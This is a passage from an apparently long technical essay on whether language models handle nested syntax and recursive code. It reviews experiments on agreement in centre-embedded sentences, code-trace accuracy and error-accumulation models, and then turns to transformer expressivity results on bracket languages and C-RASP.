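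Recognition seems the better explanation for Lampinen's result, because the examples do so little to specify the rule. In "the children build", the subject is both the noun nearest the verb and the second noun in the sentence. If Chinchilla had learned from the two-sentence prompt to match the nearest noun, it would have got every sentence in the hardest condition wrong, but it got 81% right. Matching the second noun would have worked there, but it would always have failed on the deeper sentences, where the correct noun is the third and the second is plural. Chinchilla got 61% of those right with the longer prompt. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) checks in its own experiments whether the examples fit only one rule. If they fit several, something in the model must determine which one it follows.

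Lampinen also tried eight examples with no nested clauses, such as "The magician says that the journalist is nice". Chinchilla still did much better than chance and better than the students, though replacing some of them with nested ones helped a little more. Instructions without examples helped less. Telling the model that it was taking part in a language study and should use correct grammar made almost no difference. Presenting the test sentence as one of Noam Chomsky's examples of challenging but grammatical sentences reduced errors in every condition, but accuracy in the hardest one stayed below chance. Chinchilla was not specifically trained to follow instructions, so newer models might respond better.

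This suggests that Chinchilla already knew how to make verbs agree inside nested clauses, but it doesn't show that the model could do so at any depth. Adding another level of nesting more than doubled its errors.

### GPT-4 and "pure competence"

Hardt (2025), in *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*, made a bolder suggestion. If memory is what stops people from understanding deep sentences, a model with fewer limits might show the rules of grammar more clearly than people do. Hardt generated sentences like those in the first table, up to level 4, and asked questions such as "Who saw who?". GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on which clause the question was about and how many worked examples came first:

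| Clause in question | Examples | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innermost | 0 | 100% | 50% | 38.5% | 19.5% |
| Innermost | 5 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 84.5% |
| Next one out | 0 | – | 16.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Next one out | 5 | – | 90.5% | 98% | 41% |
| Next one out | 25 | – | 99.5% | 100% | 84% |
| Next one out | 30 | – | 99.5% | 100% | 69% |

Nine people who answered similar questions in an informal survey got 89%, 61% and 53% right at levels 1 to 3. With enough examples, GPT-4 clearly did better than they did, though Hardt calls the evidence far from conclusive. GPT-4 was also poor at noticing a missing verb. With five examples it was near chance at every level, and with ten it reached 83.5% at level 2 but only 59% at level 4.

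Hardt says the examples help GPT-4 interpret the task, in reply to the charge that it was just learning from the prompt. That could explain the jump between zero and five examples, but it less easily explains why GPT-4 would need 25 examples at level 4 when five were enough for the same question at level 3.

The examples may also have made the test too easy, because they always had the same depth as the test sentence. The answer for the innermost clause is always the last two nouns before the verbs, and the answer for the next clause out is always the second-last and third-last. A model could learn to copy nouns from those positions without working out the sentence. Hardt tried to prevent this by making some noun phrases longer ("the happy teacher"), so that counting back a fixed number of words would fail. GPT-4 still reached 100% at level 3 and 63.5% at level 4 with 15 examples, but counting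 nouns instead of words would work as well as before.

Some of the low scores are probably due to strict marking. Hardt accepted only answers that matched the expected string exactly, and the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, got 0.5% right at level 1. It's hard to believe that the model couldn't understand "The teacher the student saw is happy". GPT-4's errors were more substantial. Hardt checked ten of its wrong answers at level 2, from prompts without examples, and all ten had the right subject but the wrong object.

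A later experiment avoided the problem of same-depth examples. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) gave people and 31 models the same comprehension questions. The examples in the prompts did not include the structures being tested and had at most one relative clause, as in "The doctor that the nurse called checked on the patient yesterday". On sentences at level 2, GPT-5 got 98% of the answers right and people got 32%. The people saw each word for less than half a second, could not reread, and had five seconds to answer, which may be why they did so much worse than the people in Hardt's survey. GPT-5 could hardly have copied the position of the answer from those examples, so this is stronger evidence than Hardt's that a model already had the rule before it saw the prompt, though only to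 level 2.

### A control with an invented rule

A similar question arises when developers train a model further on a particular task. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical beforehand. They propose measuring how much information the model absorbs from the training examples:

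EDL = Σᵢ (loss on example *i* before training on it − average loss of the finished model on new examples)

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the right answer. A small total loss suggests that training added little, and a large one suggests that the ability came from training. The number of examples in a prompt is only a rough equivalent of total loss. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can rule out many possible rules, so even a short prompt could teach the model something.

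A more direct control is to test whether the same kind of prompt can teach the model a rule it can't already know. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) has suitable prompts, with labelled sentences that follow either an ordinary hierarchical grammar or an artificial one based on word order. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses prompts to present whole invented languages with recursive grammars.

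For code, the invented rule could be about brackets. Normally the last bracket to open is the first to close, as in `([{}])`. In an invented language, the first to open could be the first to close, as in `([{)]}`. An experimenter would show the model two shallow examples of one order or the other, then test it on five open brackets. If it did equally well with both orders, two examples would evidently be enough to teach a closing order, and its success with ordinary brackets would be weak evidence of what it knew before. If it managed only the ordinary order, the prompt probably revealed a rule it already had. The invented rule would have to be no harder to apply than the real one, because otherwise the model might fail only because of the added difficulty. Neither Lampinen nor Hardt ran a control like this.

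### Plausible sentences can hide a failure

A test can also overstate a model's ability. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", a model could guess who chased whom from what it knows about cats and dogs. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) introduces CenterBench, a set of 9,720 questions designed to detect such guessing. The questions cover sentences with nesting levels from 1 to 6. Half are about plausible sentences and half about odd ones, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail".

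DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well on both kinds at levels 1 and 2. From level 3 they did better on the plausible ones, and by level 6 the average gap was more than 9 percentage points. It was much larger for Claude on the easiest questions, which ask who did what:

| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, easiest questions | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% |
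| Level 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% |
| Level 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% |
| Level 6, with extended thinking | 94.6% | 91.9% |

If Claude had been tested only on plausible sentences, it would have seemed to cope fairly well at level 6. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that models lean more on meaning as the structure gets harder. That is a reasonable reading, but the implausible sentences also have rarer and often longer verbs. In a run such as "trumpeted at echolocated roared", it is difficult to tell where one verb stops and the next begins, and this problem also gets worse with depth.

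Some of the test questions are doubtful. On plausible sentences at level 1, Claude got 99.2% of the easiest questions right but only 44.5% of the hardest, so embedding can't be the main difficulty. One of the hard questions asks for the "consequence" of the dog's "involvement" in "The dog that the mailman startled barked", and the answer key has "none". The comparison with people is also weak. Madhusudan and colleagues report that plausibility sometimes helped people and sometimes didn't, but they tested one sentence of each kind per level, and three people read each sentence.

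### What this means for tests of code

Experimenters need to explain a code test's conventions. In Beger and Dutta's traces, models often made mistakes on the lines that define functions. Python executes a `def` line when it creates the function, but a reader could easily leave that line out of a trace. One worked example without recursion would make the convention clear. To compare models with programmers, experimenters should give both groups the same instructions, examples and feedback.

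Worked examples should be shallower than the test programs, perhaps with one or two open calls when the test programs have five, and the position of the answer should vary. The test can also be run with examples as deep as the test programs. If the model does much better with those, that would suggest it is copying. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) warns that after seeing three labelled pairs of sentences, models can solve many grammar tests by surface similarity alone.

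The answer format shouldn't add a task of its own. A question about line numbers makes the model count lines unless the test prints a number beside each one. Even reasoning models count unreliably. On CenterBench, Claude and DeepSeek sometimes found the right number of things mentioned in a sentence and then rejected it. Long answers can also run into output limits, as came up in the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Comparing the probabilities of two possible answers avoids both problems. Each option should be correct equally often, because otherwise a preference like Chinchilla's for plural verbs could look like a missing rule.

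Names can also give answers away, as cats and dogs do in sentences. Consider this function:

```python
def double(n):
    if n == 0: return 0
    return 3 + double(n - 1)
```

If a recursive function called `double` actually triples its input, `double(4)` returns 12, but a model that relies on the name will answer 8. If the function were called `triple`, the same model would be right without tracing any calls. Calling it `f` removes the hint. A careful test would use all three names at every depth. If accuracy stayed steady with `triple` but fell with `f` and `double`, the model was probably relying more on the name as the recursion got deeper. The names should also be about equally short and common, so that the test doesn't repeat CenterBench's problem with awkward verbs.

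## Can the shape of the decline tell a missing rule from a lack of resources?

Even a model with the right rule and ample resources to apply it would lose some accuracy to occasional slips as programs grow. If a fair test shows a decline, an experimenter needs to know how much of it such slips alone would cause before interpreting the curve.

Suppose the model gets each step right with probability *p*, that a slip at one step makes a slip elsewhere no more or less likely, and that the model never corrects a mistake. It gets two steps right with probability *p* × *p*, and *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ. To find the length at which success falls to some level *s*, set *p*ⁿ = *s* and take logarithms:

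*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

At *p* = 0.99, half of all runs contain a mistake by about 69 steps. At *p* = 0.999, half do by about 693 steps, so a model that makes mistakes a tenth as often can handle a task ten times as long. Running `fib(20)` executes 32,836 lines, so a model would have to make a mistake less than once in 47,000 lines to have an even chance of tracing it correctly.

Plotting accuracy against depth makes the decline look steeper than plotting it against the number of operations. In a full binary expression, every operation combines two smaller expressions, down to plain numbers at the bottom. For example, `((8-4)-(2-1))` has depth 2 and three operations. An expression of depth *d* has 2ᵈ − 1 operations, so each new level roughly doubles the number of operations.

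| Depth | Operations | Accuracy at *p* = 0.99 | Accuracy at *p* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% |

At *p* = 0.99, accuracy falls from 73% at depth 5 to 8% at depth 8, even though the rule stays the same. In a chain like `(8-(4-(2-1)))`, where each level adds one operation, the same model would still be right 92% of the time at depth 8. Someone who saw only the graph of the steeper decline might wrongly conclude that the model cannot handle recursion beyond about six levels.

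*Faith and Fate* (2023) proves that if errors at each step are independent, the chance of failure approaches certainty exponentially as the task grows. The paper concludes that transformers will fail rapidly on long problems, but notes that the proof isn't specific to them. The proof would apply equally to an accountant who knows how to add but makes a mistake once in a hundred additions, so it can't show that a rule is missing.

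### What each explanation predicts

An experimenter can look at more than the curve. It also helps to know where the first mistake falls, what kind of mistake it is, and whether it happens again on a fresh attempt. These are the patterns one would expect in the simplest cases:

| Explanation | Accuracy as size grows | First mistake | Kind of mistake | Fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right rule, random slips | Falls by the same factor with each added step | Equally likely at every step the model reaches | Varied | Fail in different places |
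| Right rule, too few resources | Holds up, then falls when the load passes a limit | Where the load is heaviest, such as the most open calls | Lost or swapped values, unfinished traces | Fail around the same place, often with different answers |
| Shortcut instead of the rule | Falls wherever the two disagree, at any size | The first step where they disagree | The shortcut's own answer | Give the same wrong answer |
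| Right rule, outweighed by something else | Depends on content more than size | Where a familiar pattern appears | The familiar answer | Mostly give the same wrong answer |
| Faulty test | Falls when the format starts to matter | No particular step | Missing or wrongly rejected answers | Fail for the same reason |

The kind of mistake a model makes is often the most useful clue. Suppose a model ignores brackets and subtracts from left to right. It will get `(((8-4)-2)-1)` and much longer expressions bracketed the same way right, but it will answer 1 instead of 5 for `(8-(4-(2-1)))`. An experimenter who works out the shortcut's answers in advance can check whether the model's errors match them.

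Repeated attempts also help tell the two causes apart. A model with *p* = 0.99 has an even chance of getting a 69-step program right, so five independent attempts would include at least one correct answer 97% of the time, while the left-to-right model would be wrong all five times. Each attempt needs a separate conversation, because earlier failures can affect later answers. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 8 reasoning tasks and found that leaving failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20% and led to new errors with a similar structure.

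The rows of the table overlap. For example, a model short of attention might confuse the same two variables every time, which would look like a shortcut. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026), most of the decline on longer problems came from a few types of error, while other types barely became more common. This is evidence against noise that affects every step equally, but it fits either a shortcut or a shortage of one particular resource.

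### Cliffs, and the edge of the training range

A sudden fall doesn't require a sudden change inside the model. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest that small errors in attention add up unnoticed and change the output only when their total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: *r*, a noise rate, and *q*, roughly how many wrong directions an error can plausibly take. When *q* is 2, accuracy at length *c* simplifies to:

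accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

With *r* = 0.0005, the threshold model's accuracy is 99% at length 20, 71% at 40 and 27% at 80. Independent slips that also brought accuracy to 50% at about 54 steps would give 77%, 60% and 36%. The threshold model's accuracy stays high for longer and then drops faster, even though nothing changes at the length where the drop begins.

Raju and Netrapalli compared the formula with about 200,000 answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight tasks, including reversing lists and multiplying numbers. It fitted nearly all the results, whereas the formula for independent slips did not fit well. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. They suspected the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they told it to follow one digit-by-digit procedure, the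 formula fitted those results too.

That irregular result is a better clue to the model's method than any of the smooth declines. The good fits are weaker evidence of a cause, because a version of the formula in which noise builds up more slowly fitted about as well. Raju and Netrapalli preferred their version because its values of *q* were easier to interpret.

Neither formula includes the maximum training depth, so a sharp drop just past that depth needs another explanation. For example, a model trained on full binary expressions up to depth 5 might score 97% at depth 5 and 20% at depth 6. A constant slip rate would give 94% at depth 6. For the score to fall to 20%, the slip rate would have to jump from 0.1% to 2.5% per operation just past the maximum training depth.

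If another copy is trained up to depth 7 and the drop moves to depth 8, the drop depends on the training range. If it stays at depth 6, a fixed limit is more likely. A move wouldn't prove that the rule is missing, because training may also affect how much of its memory a network can use, as Zaremba and Sutskever guessed about their LSTMs. The test also requires a model whose training range is known.

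### When earlier mistakes cause later ones

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption of a constant slip rate with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. In the main experiment it had to answer without writing out its working.

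All but the two smallest of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were almost perfect on the first turn. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, 86% of its runs would have been perfect through turn 15.

Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn on its own. They counted an update as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. This per-turn accuracy fell as the conversation went on, so *p* was not constant.

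Either the growing length of the conversation or the model's own mistakes could have caused this. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, which works much like teacher forcing, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models did worse on turn 100 than at the start, so length mattered. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect. But accuracy on turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose, even in these large models, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

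A shortage of memory or attention can't easily explain the effect, because the correct and incorrect histories had the same format and number of turns. Instead, the earlier wrong sums seem to outweigh the rule, since another wrong sum is a plausible continuation of the series. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) likewise found that, in long written answers, earlier errors and length each made later errors more likely.

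Qwen3's reasoning models showed no self-conditioning. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get answers right instead of continuing a pattern, or that the models may have started each turn afresh because the conversation did not keep their earlier reasoning. The second explanation fits *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), where the error rate per move stayed stable as a Tower of Hanoi puzzle grew, as long as each move ran separately.

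Taking a majority vote among several answers on each turn helped Gemma3-12B only slightly. Voting should have corrected most independent mistakes, so the answers probably shared many of the same ones.

The experiment rules out a missing plan or missing facts as the cause, since the prompt supplied both. It is weaker evidence about recursion, because the model had only one running total to maintain and never had to set one calculation aside while it finished another. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, which would mean about one slip in 9,750 steps if slips were independent. We can't infer from this how many unfinished calls it could keep track of at once.

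### Counting mistakes step by step

A success curve can fall in much the same way whether the error rate per step is constant or rising. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) therefore measured the hazard, which is the chance of a mistake at a given step when there has been none so far. Qwen3-8B worked through 20 ledgers of 400 records each. For each record, it had to increase a counter by one, copy a code, add two numbers, and say whether the code had appeared before.

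The counter was right on all 8,000 lines, but the hazard for recognizing repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The rise came from repeats 150 or 300 steps apart, which could occur only later in the run, and from new codes that the model mistook for repeats. The model missed repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier about equally often in both halves, so it was not getting worse at the same job. A single accuracy curve for the whole task would not have shown these differences.

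In a follow-up, Serval secretly added 10 to the counter partway through each run. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number without correcting it, still applying the rule of adding one. Similarly, if a model tracing a recursive function gets one returned value wrong, every later line that uses the value may be wrong too, even if the model follows the code correctly. A fair marking scheme should therefore also check whether each line follows from the line before it.

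Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, found a rising slip rate on puzzles where a model has to reorder a list by swapping neighbouring items. A rate that started at 2% and rose by 0.1 percentage points with each step fit GPT-4o's results better than a constant rate. With that increase, the success rate falls to 50% after about 22 steps instead of 35. But the model had to find the right swaps as well as keep track of the list, so some of the increase may reflect harder searches.

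Recovery has the opposite effect on the curve. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simple model in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming a permanent failure. With no correction, about 5% of runs are free of errors after 100 steps. With a 25% chance per step of catching an error, about 60% are. Two code models with the same slip rate and the same rule could therefore have very different curves.

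### Early mistakes in long problems

Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi (2025), in *seqBench*, described mazes in words and asked models to list every action needed to reach a goal. The mazes had 40 × 40 rooms, with two locked doors on the route and keys to collect. Success fell with the number of actions, *L*, roughly as e^(−*L*/*L*₀). The constant *L*₀ is the length at which about 37% of attempts succeed, and it ranged from 85.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1.6 for Llama 3.2 3B.

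This is the *p*ⁿ formula in another notation, with *p* = e^(−1/*L*₀). It gives a success rate of 98.8% per action for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54% for the Llama model. The curve alone would suggest that the models were making independent slips at a constant rate.

The positions of the first mistakes show that slips are not independent. If they were, step 5 would be equally risky in a problem of any length, but Ramezanali and colleagues found that a mistake at that step was substantially more likely in an 80-step problem than in a 20-step one. The curve doesn't show this because it depends only on the combined chance of getting through all the steps, which can be the same whether the risk is small at every step or large near the beginning.

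Ramezanali and colleagues think that the expected complexity of the whole problem affects the model's reasoning from the outset. A simpler possibility is that longer routes are harder to find, so a model is more likely to start in the wrong direction. In *seqBench* the models had to find the path and follow it, whereas Sinha and colleagues had removed the need for planning. If this explanation is right, early mistakes might be less common in code tracing, where the program determines the route.

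*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) also found early mistakes in mathematical reasoning. Among 14 models, first mistakes were most common at steps 3 to 5. If the chance of a mistake were the same at every step, first mistakes would be most common at step 1, because a run can only make its first mistake at a later step if it got every earlier step right.

Ramezanali and colleagues also varied other features of the maze while keeping the route between 40 and 60 actions. When they added one misleading fact for every useful one, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate fell from over 70% to about 20%. Adding locked doors also lowered it. The model's slip rate therefore depends on the rest of the problem. Llama 4 Maverick rarely invented a move but often left out necessary ones.

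### Separating length from look-back

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, studied something closer to the problem of keeping values for later. They gave 15 openly available models written procedures of 5 to 95 arithmetic steps, with every operation spelled out. Across the 55,000 examples, some procedures made each step depend on the value just before it, while others let a step use values from up to seven steps back.

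On average, the models' first answers were right 63% of the time at 5 steps and 20% of the time at 95. Accuracy would fall much faster if the chance of a slip were the same at every step. An accuracy of 63% at 5 steps implies a per-step accuracy *p* of about 0.91, which would leave fewer than one run in 6,000 correct at 95 steps.

Averaging across models can produce such a gentle curve even if each model has a constant error rate per step. Suppose one model has *p* = 0.999 and another has *p* = 0.9. Their average accuracy is 79% at 5 steps and 45% at 95. A single model with a constant error rate that scored 79% at 5 steps would score only 1% at 95. The weaker model soon fails almost every time, so after that the average mostly reflects the stronger one. Panda and colleagues' average also combined easy and hard operations. Accuracy on addition and subtraction was almost 35 percentage points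 higher than on multiplication and division, where some answers were extremely large.

The look-back experiment is more informative about dependencies. Panda and colleagues kept the range of lengths and the mixture of operations the same, but let steps use values from up to seven steps back instead of only the preceding one. This lowered average accuracy by about 24 points. The number of steps therefore can't be the whole explanation, and neither can ignorance of the procedure, since the prompt stated every step. Most likely, the models had trouble finding or keeping the earlier values. Tracing a recursive function also involves finding and keeping earlier values, but these procedures, unlike recursion, could use them in any order.

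Many outputs failed because they had no readable answer. As procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps, the share of outputs with a readable answer fell by about 25 points, which could account for more than half of the 43-point fall in accuracy. Models were also more likely to write out too few steps when procedures were longer. Both problems fit a lack of resources or an unsuitable answer format better than they fit a shortcut, because a model using a shortcut would normally finish and give a wrong number. But a model might also stop early because it had lost its place.

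### Applying this to code traces

We can apply the same arithmetic to the traces that Beger and Dutta collected. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 84.8% of traces with 5 to 10 lines right, which implies a slip rate of about 2.2% per line if we use the middle of that range. At that rate, it would have got about 49% of traces with 25 to 40 lines right, but it got 24%.

The number of lines alone doesn't explain the decline. Gemini's early mistakes may have led to more mistakes, or it may have lost track of older values. But the longer traces also came from different programs, whose individual lines may have been harder to follow. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter could have the model trace the same loop or recursive function for different numbers of steps and record the first wrong line each time. If an error at line 10 is more likely in a 40-line trace than in a 12-line trace of the same function,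 slips at a constant rate can't explain the difference. The experimenter could then check whether the wrong line matches the answer a particular shortcut would give, and whether the same error recurs in a fresh conversation.

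## Which limits on depth and length come from the transformer itself?

Some limits follow from how a transformer works, whatever text it learned from. Computer scientists often study them with strings of brackets, which have little structure besides nesting. A string is balanced if every bracket has a partner of the same kind and the last bracket to open is the first to close. So `([]{()})` is balanced, but `([)]` is not, because the round bracket closes while the square one is still open. The balanced strings form a Dyck language. A depth-limited version excludes any string with more than *D* brackets open at once. Open brackets correspond to the waiting calls on Python's stack.

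One way to check a string is to cancel neighbouring pairs, then cancel the pairs that have become neighbours, and so on:

| | Brackets left | Pairs that cancel next |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `([]{()})` | `[]` and `()` |
| After round 1 | `({})` | `{}` |
| After round 2 | `()` | `()` |
| After round 3 | none | |

Each round removes the innermost pairs everywhere in the string at once, so the number of rounds equals the depth, however long the string is. In `([)]`, no neighbouring brackets match, so nothing can be removed and the string fails the check.

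*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) explains how to write this procedure directly into a transformer's weights, using a method adapted from Yao and colleagues. Each token carries a marker that shows whether its bracket is still unmatched. In each round, attention finds the nearest unmatched bracket on either side, and the rest of the layer compares the brackets and clears the marker if they match. Tokens can attend to later tokens in this construction, which an ordinary language model doesn't allow. A round takes about one layer, so a transformer with *D* layers for this job can check strings of depth *D*, but at depth *D* + 1 it runs out of layers before every pair is matched.

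### Does every level of nesting need its own layer?

That limit comes from the cancelling method, and other methods avoid it. With only one kind of bracket, counting is enough, and the *Cookbook* gives a two-layer transformer that works at any depth. It treats `(` as +1 and `)` as −1. The first layer averages these numbers over everything read so far and flags each position where the average is negative, which means more brackets have closed than opened. The second layer averages the flags. A string is balanced if there are no flags and the numbers average zero at the end. For `())(` the running totals are 1, 0, −1 and 0, so the final total is zero but the third bracket is flagged. According to Yang and colleagues, transformers trained on examples learn to simulate this algorithm.

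Counting needs numerical precision rather than layers. In a string of *n* brackets, the average of the flags can be as small as 1/*n*² when the string contains an error. With 1,000 brackets, the network may have to distinguish one millionth from zero.

Counting alone can't handle several kinds of bracket, since `([)]` has the right number of each but nests them incorrectly. But a transformer could count to find the depth of each bracket, then attend from each closing bracket to the most recent opening bracket at the same depth. In `([]{()})`, the `}` closes at depth 2, and the most recent bracket to open at depth 2 is `{`, so they match. This takes the same number of layers at any depth, provided that precision grows with the length of the string.

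Running out of layers is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures on nested code. GPT-3 had 96 layers (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025, *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*). Even with the cancelling method, that would be enough for brackets nested dozens deep, although a real model needs its layers for other things too. GPT-5.2 almost certainly has far more than ten layers, yet it failed on most programs in the invented robot language at a depth cap of 10.

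Evaluating a nested expression is harder than matching its brackets. A transformer can do only a fixed number of steps in sequence before it writes each token. Theorists describe what it can compute in those steps using TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve if their gates can count. Bracket matching is in TC⁰ at any depth. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) explains that evaluating true-or-false formulas such as `((A and B) or not C)`, nested to any depth, is probably not in TC⁰, though this depends on an unproved conjecture. A model that has to answer immediately might therefore recognise the structure of a very deep formula but be unable to evaluate it.

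Extra computation can remove this barrier. A transformer that writes out enough intermediate steps can represent any computation. Another option is to run the same layers repeatedly. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) proved in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* that about log *N* repetitions are enough to check an input of length *N* against any context-free grammar, the standard kind for describing code syntax. But the general method also needs blank tokens as working space, and their number grows as *N*⁶.

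### What a transformer can represent and what it learns

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. The standard example is parity, the task of saying whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s, which is in TC⁰. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained four-layer transformers on 65,536 examples of eight-digit strings. The networks got only 50% to 59% of the training examples right, although there are just 256 such strings.

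Hahn and Rofin had suggested a reason for this. Changing any single digit changes the answer, and they showed that a transformer computes such a sensitive function badly if its weights are even slightly wrong. The good solutions are isolated points in the space of possible weights, so training easily misses them.

Theorists use a small programming language called C-RASP to describe the solutions that transformers tend to learn in a form that also works on longer inputs. At each position in a string, a C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet some condition, compare such counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". It has no way to look something up, such as the latest value of `x`. This program, simplified from one in Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, accepts balanced strings of round brackets up to depth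 4:

```text
opened   = number of "(" so far
closed   = number of ")" so far
in_range = opened - closed is at least 0 and at most 4
accept   = in_range has been true at every position, and opened = closed
```

Deleting "and at most 4" gives a program for any depth. Neither version depends on the length of the string.

Huang and colleagues (2025) connected C-RASP to learning by considering an idealised learner that always picks the simplest transformer consistent with every example up to some length. If C-RASP can express the task, this learner eventually gets longer inputs right too. Real training doesn't match this ideal, but transformers do tend to succeed on longer inputs when a task is in C-RASP and fail when it isn't.

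*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* adds a link to the number of layers. Its authors proved that C-RASP programs are equivalent to transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. Each layer corresponds to one level of counting inside counting. This implies a real layer limit for some tasks, such as recognising strings with exactly *k* alternating blocks of *a*'s and *b*'s (`aabbba` has three). In theory, each extra block beyond three needs one more layer. The accuracy of trained transformers followed the theory closely:

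| Blocks | Layers needed in theory | 2 layers | 4 layers | 6 layers | 8 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 6 | 6% | 52% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 8 | 2% | 6% | 49% | 96% | 98% |
| 12 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 4% | 30% | 62% |

With 12 blocks, ten layers are enough in theory, but the trained network reached only 62%. These strings use up layers even though they have no nesting, because the network has to establish a series of facts in order, each of which depends on the one before.

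Shallow nesting doesn't guarantee success on longer strings either. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) compares two simple patterns. Strings in the first are built from the pieces `ab` and `bbaa` in any order, and strings in the second from `ab` and `aabb`. If `a` opens a bracket and `b` closes it, the second pattern's pieces are `()` and `(())`, so the nesting is never more than two deep. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 letters handled longer strings well for the first pattern but poorly for the second.

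In the first pattern, counting identifies which piece the string is in, because *a*'s outnumber *b*'s only in the middle of `ab` and *b*'s outnumber *a*'s only in the middle of `bbaa`. In the second pattern, *a*'s outnumber *b*'s in the middle of both pieces, so having more *a*'s doesn't identify the piece.

### How long do the training examples have to be?

Suppose a learner knows a limit on the size of the correct C-RASP program and sees the correct label for every string up to some maximum length. How large must that maximum be to guarantee that whatever program the learner picks is also right on all longer strings?

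*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that no procedure can compute such a length in general, even for programs with only two levels of counting. With such a procedure, we could decide whether two programs always agree by comparing them on every string up to that length. The paper shows that an answer to that question would also settle whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which Matiyasevich proved no procedure can do.

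A version of the bracket program that caps the depth at 40 agrees with an uncapped version on every string of fewer than 82 brackets, because a balanced string that exceeds the cap needs at least 41 opening and 41 closing brackets. Doubling the cap adds only one binary digit to the program but roughly doubles the length of the shortest string on which the two versions differ.

The paper does find a bound for transformers with fixed precision everywhere, including inside attention. Strings of length exponential in the program's size are always enough, and in the worst case they are necessary.

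These are worst cases, so they don't make brackets hard to learn from short examples. A learner biased toward simple programs would probably drop the cap. But they mean that passing every test up to some length can't, in general, guarantee success on longer inputs.

### Written working has to generalize too

A transformer that writes out its steps can represent any computation, but it also has to learn a way of writing them that still works when the sequence of steps is longer than any in training. Kraus and colleagues proved that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of marking position, steps that C-RASP can describe can solve only problems in TC⁰. Requiring the model to generalize to longer sequences of steps therefore removes much of the theoretical advantage of writing them out.

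The paper identifies two obstacles: copying arbitrary strings and finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. Tracing code constantly requires the second, because a variable `x` holds whatever value it was last assigned.

Their solution is to give every storage location its own label, with as many labels as the problem needs, and to record changes instead of values. Suppose `x` goes from 0 to 1, back to 0, and then to 1 again. It has changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so it must now be 1. The model can work this out by counting the entries labelled `x`, without finding the latest one. They proved that, with this format, a transformer can learn to simulate any computer program and generalise to longer runs, at least under the idealised model of learning.

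In experiments, small transformers trained to write out their working failed on longer examples of parity and true-or-false formulas, but adding labels and records of changes improved the results. Comments recording each change of a variable also helped existing language models, including Llama 3.3 70B, find the variable's final value. So when a model fails on long traces, the cause may be the format of its working, even if it has plenty of room to write.

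### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

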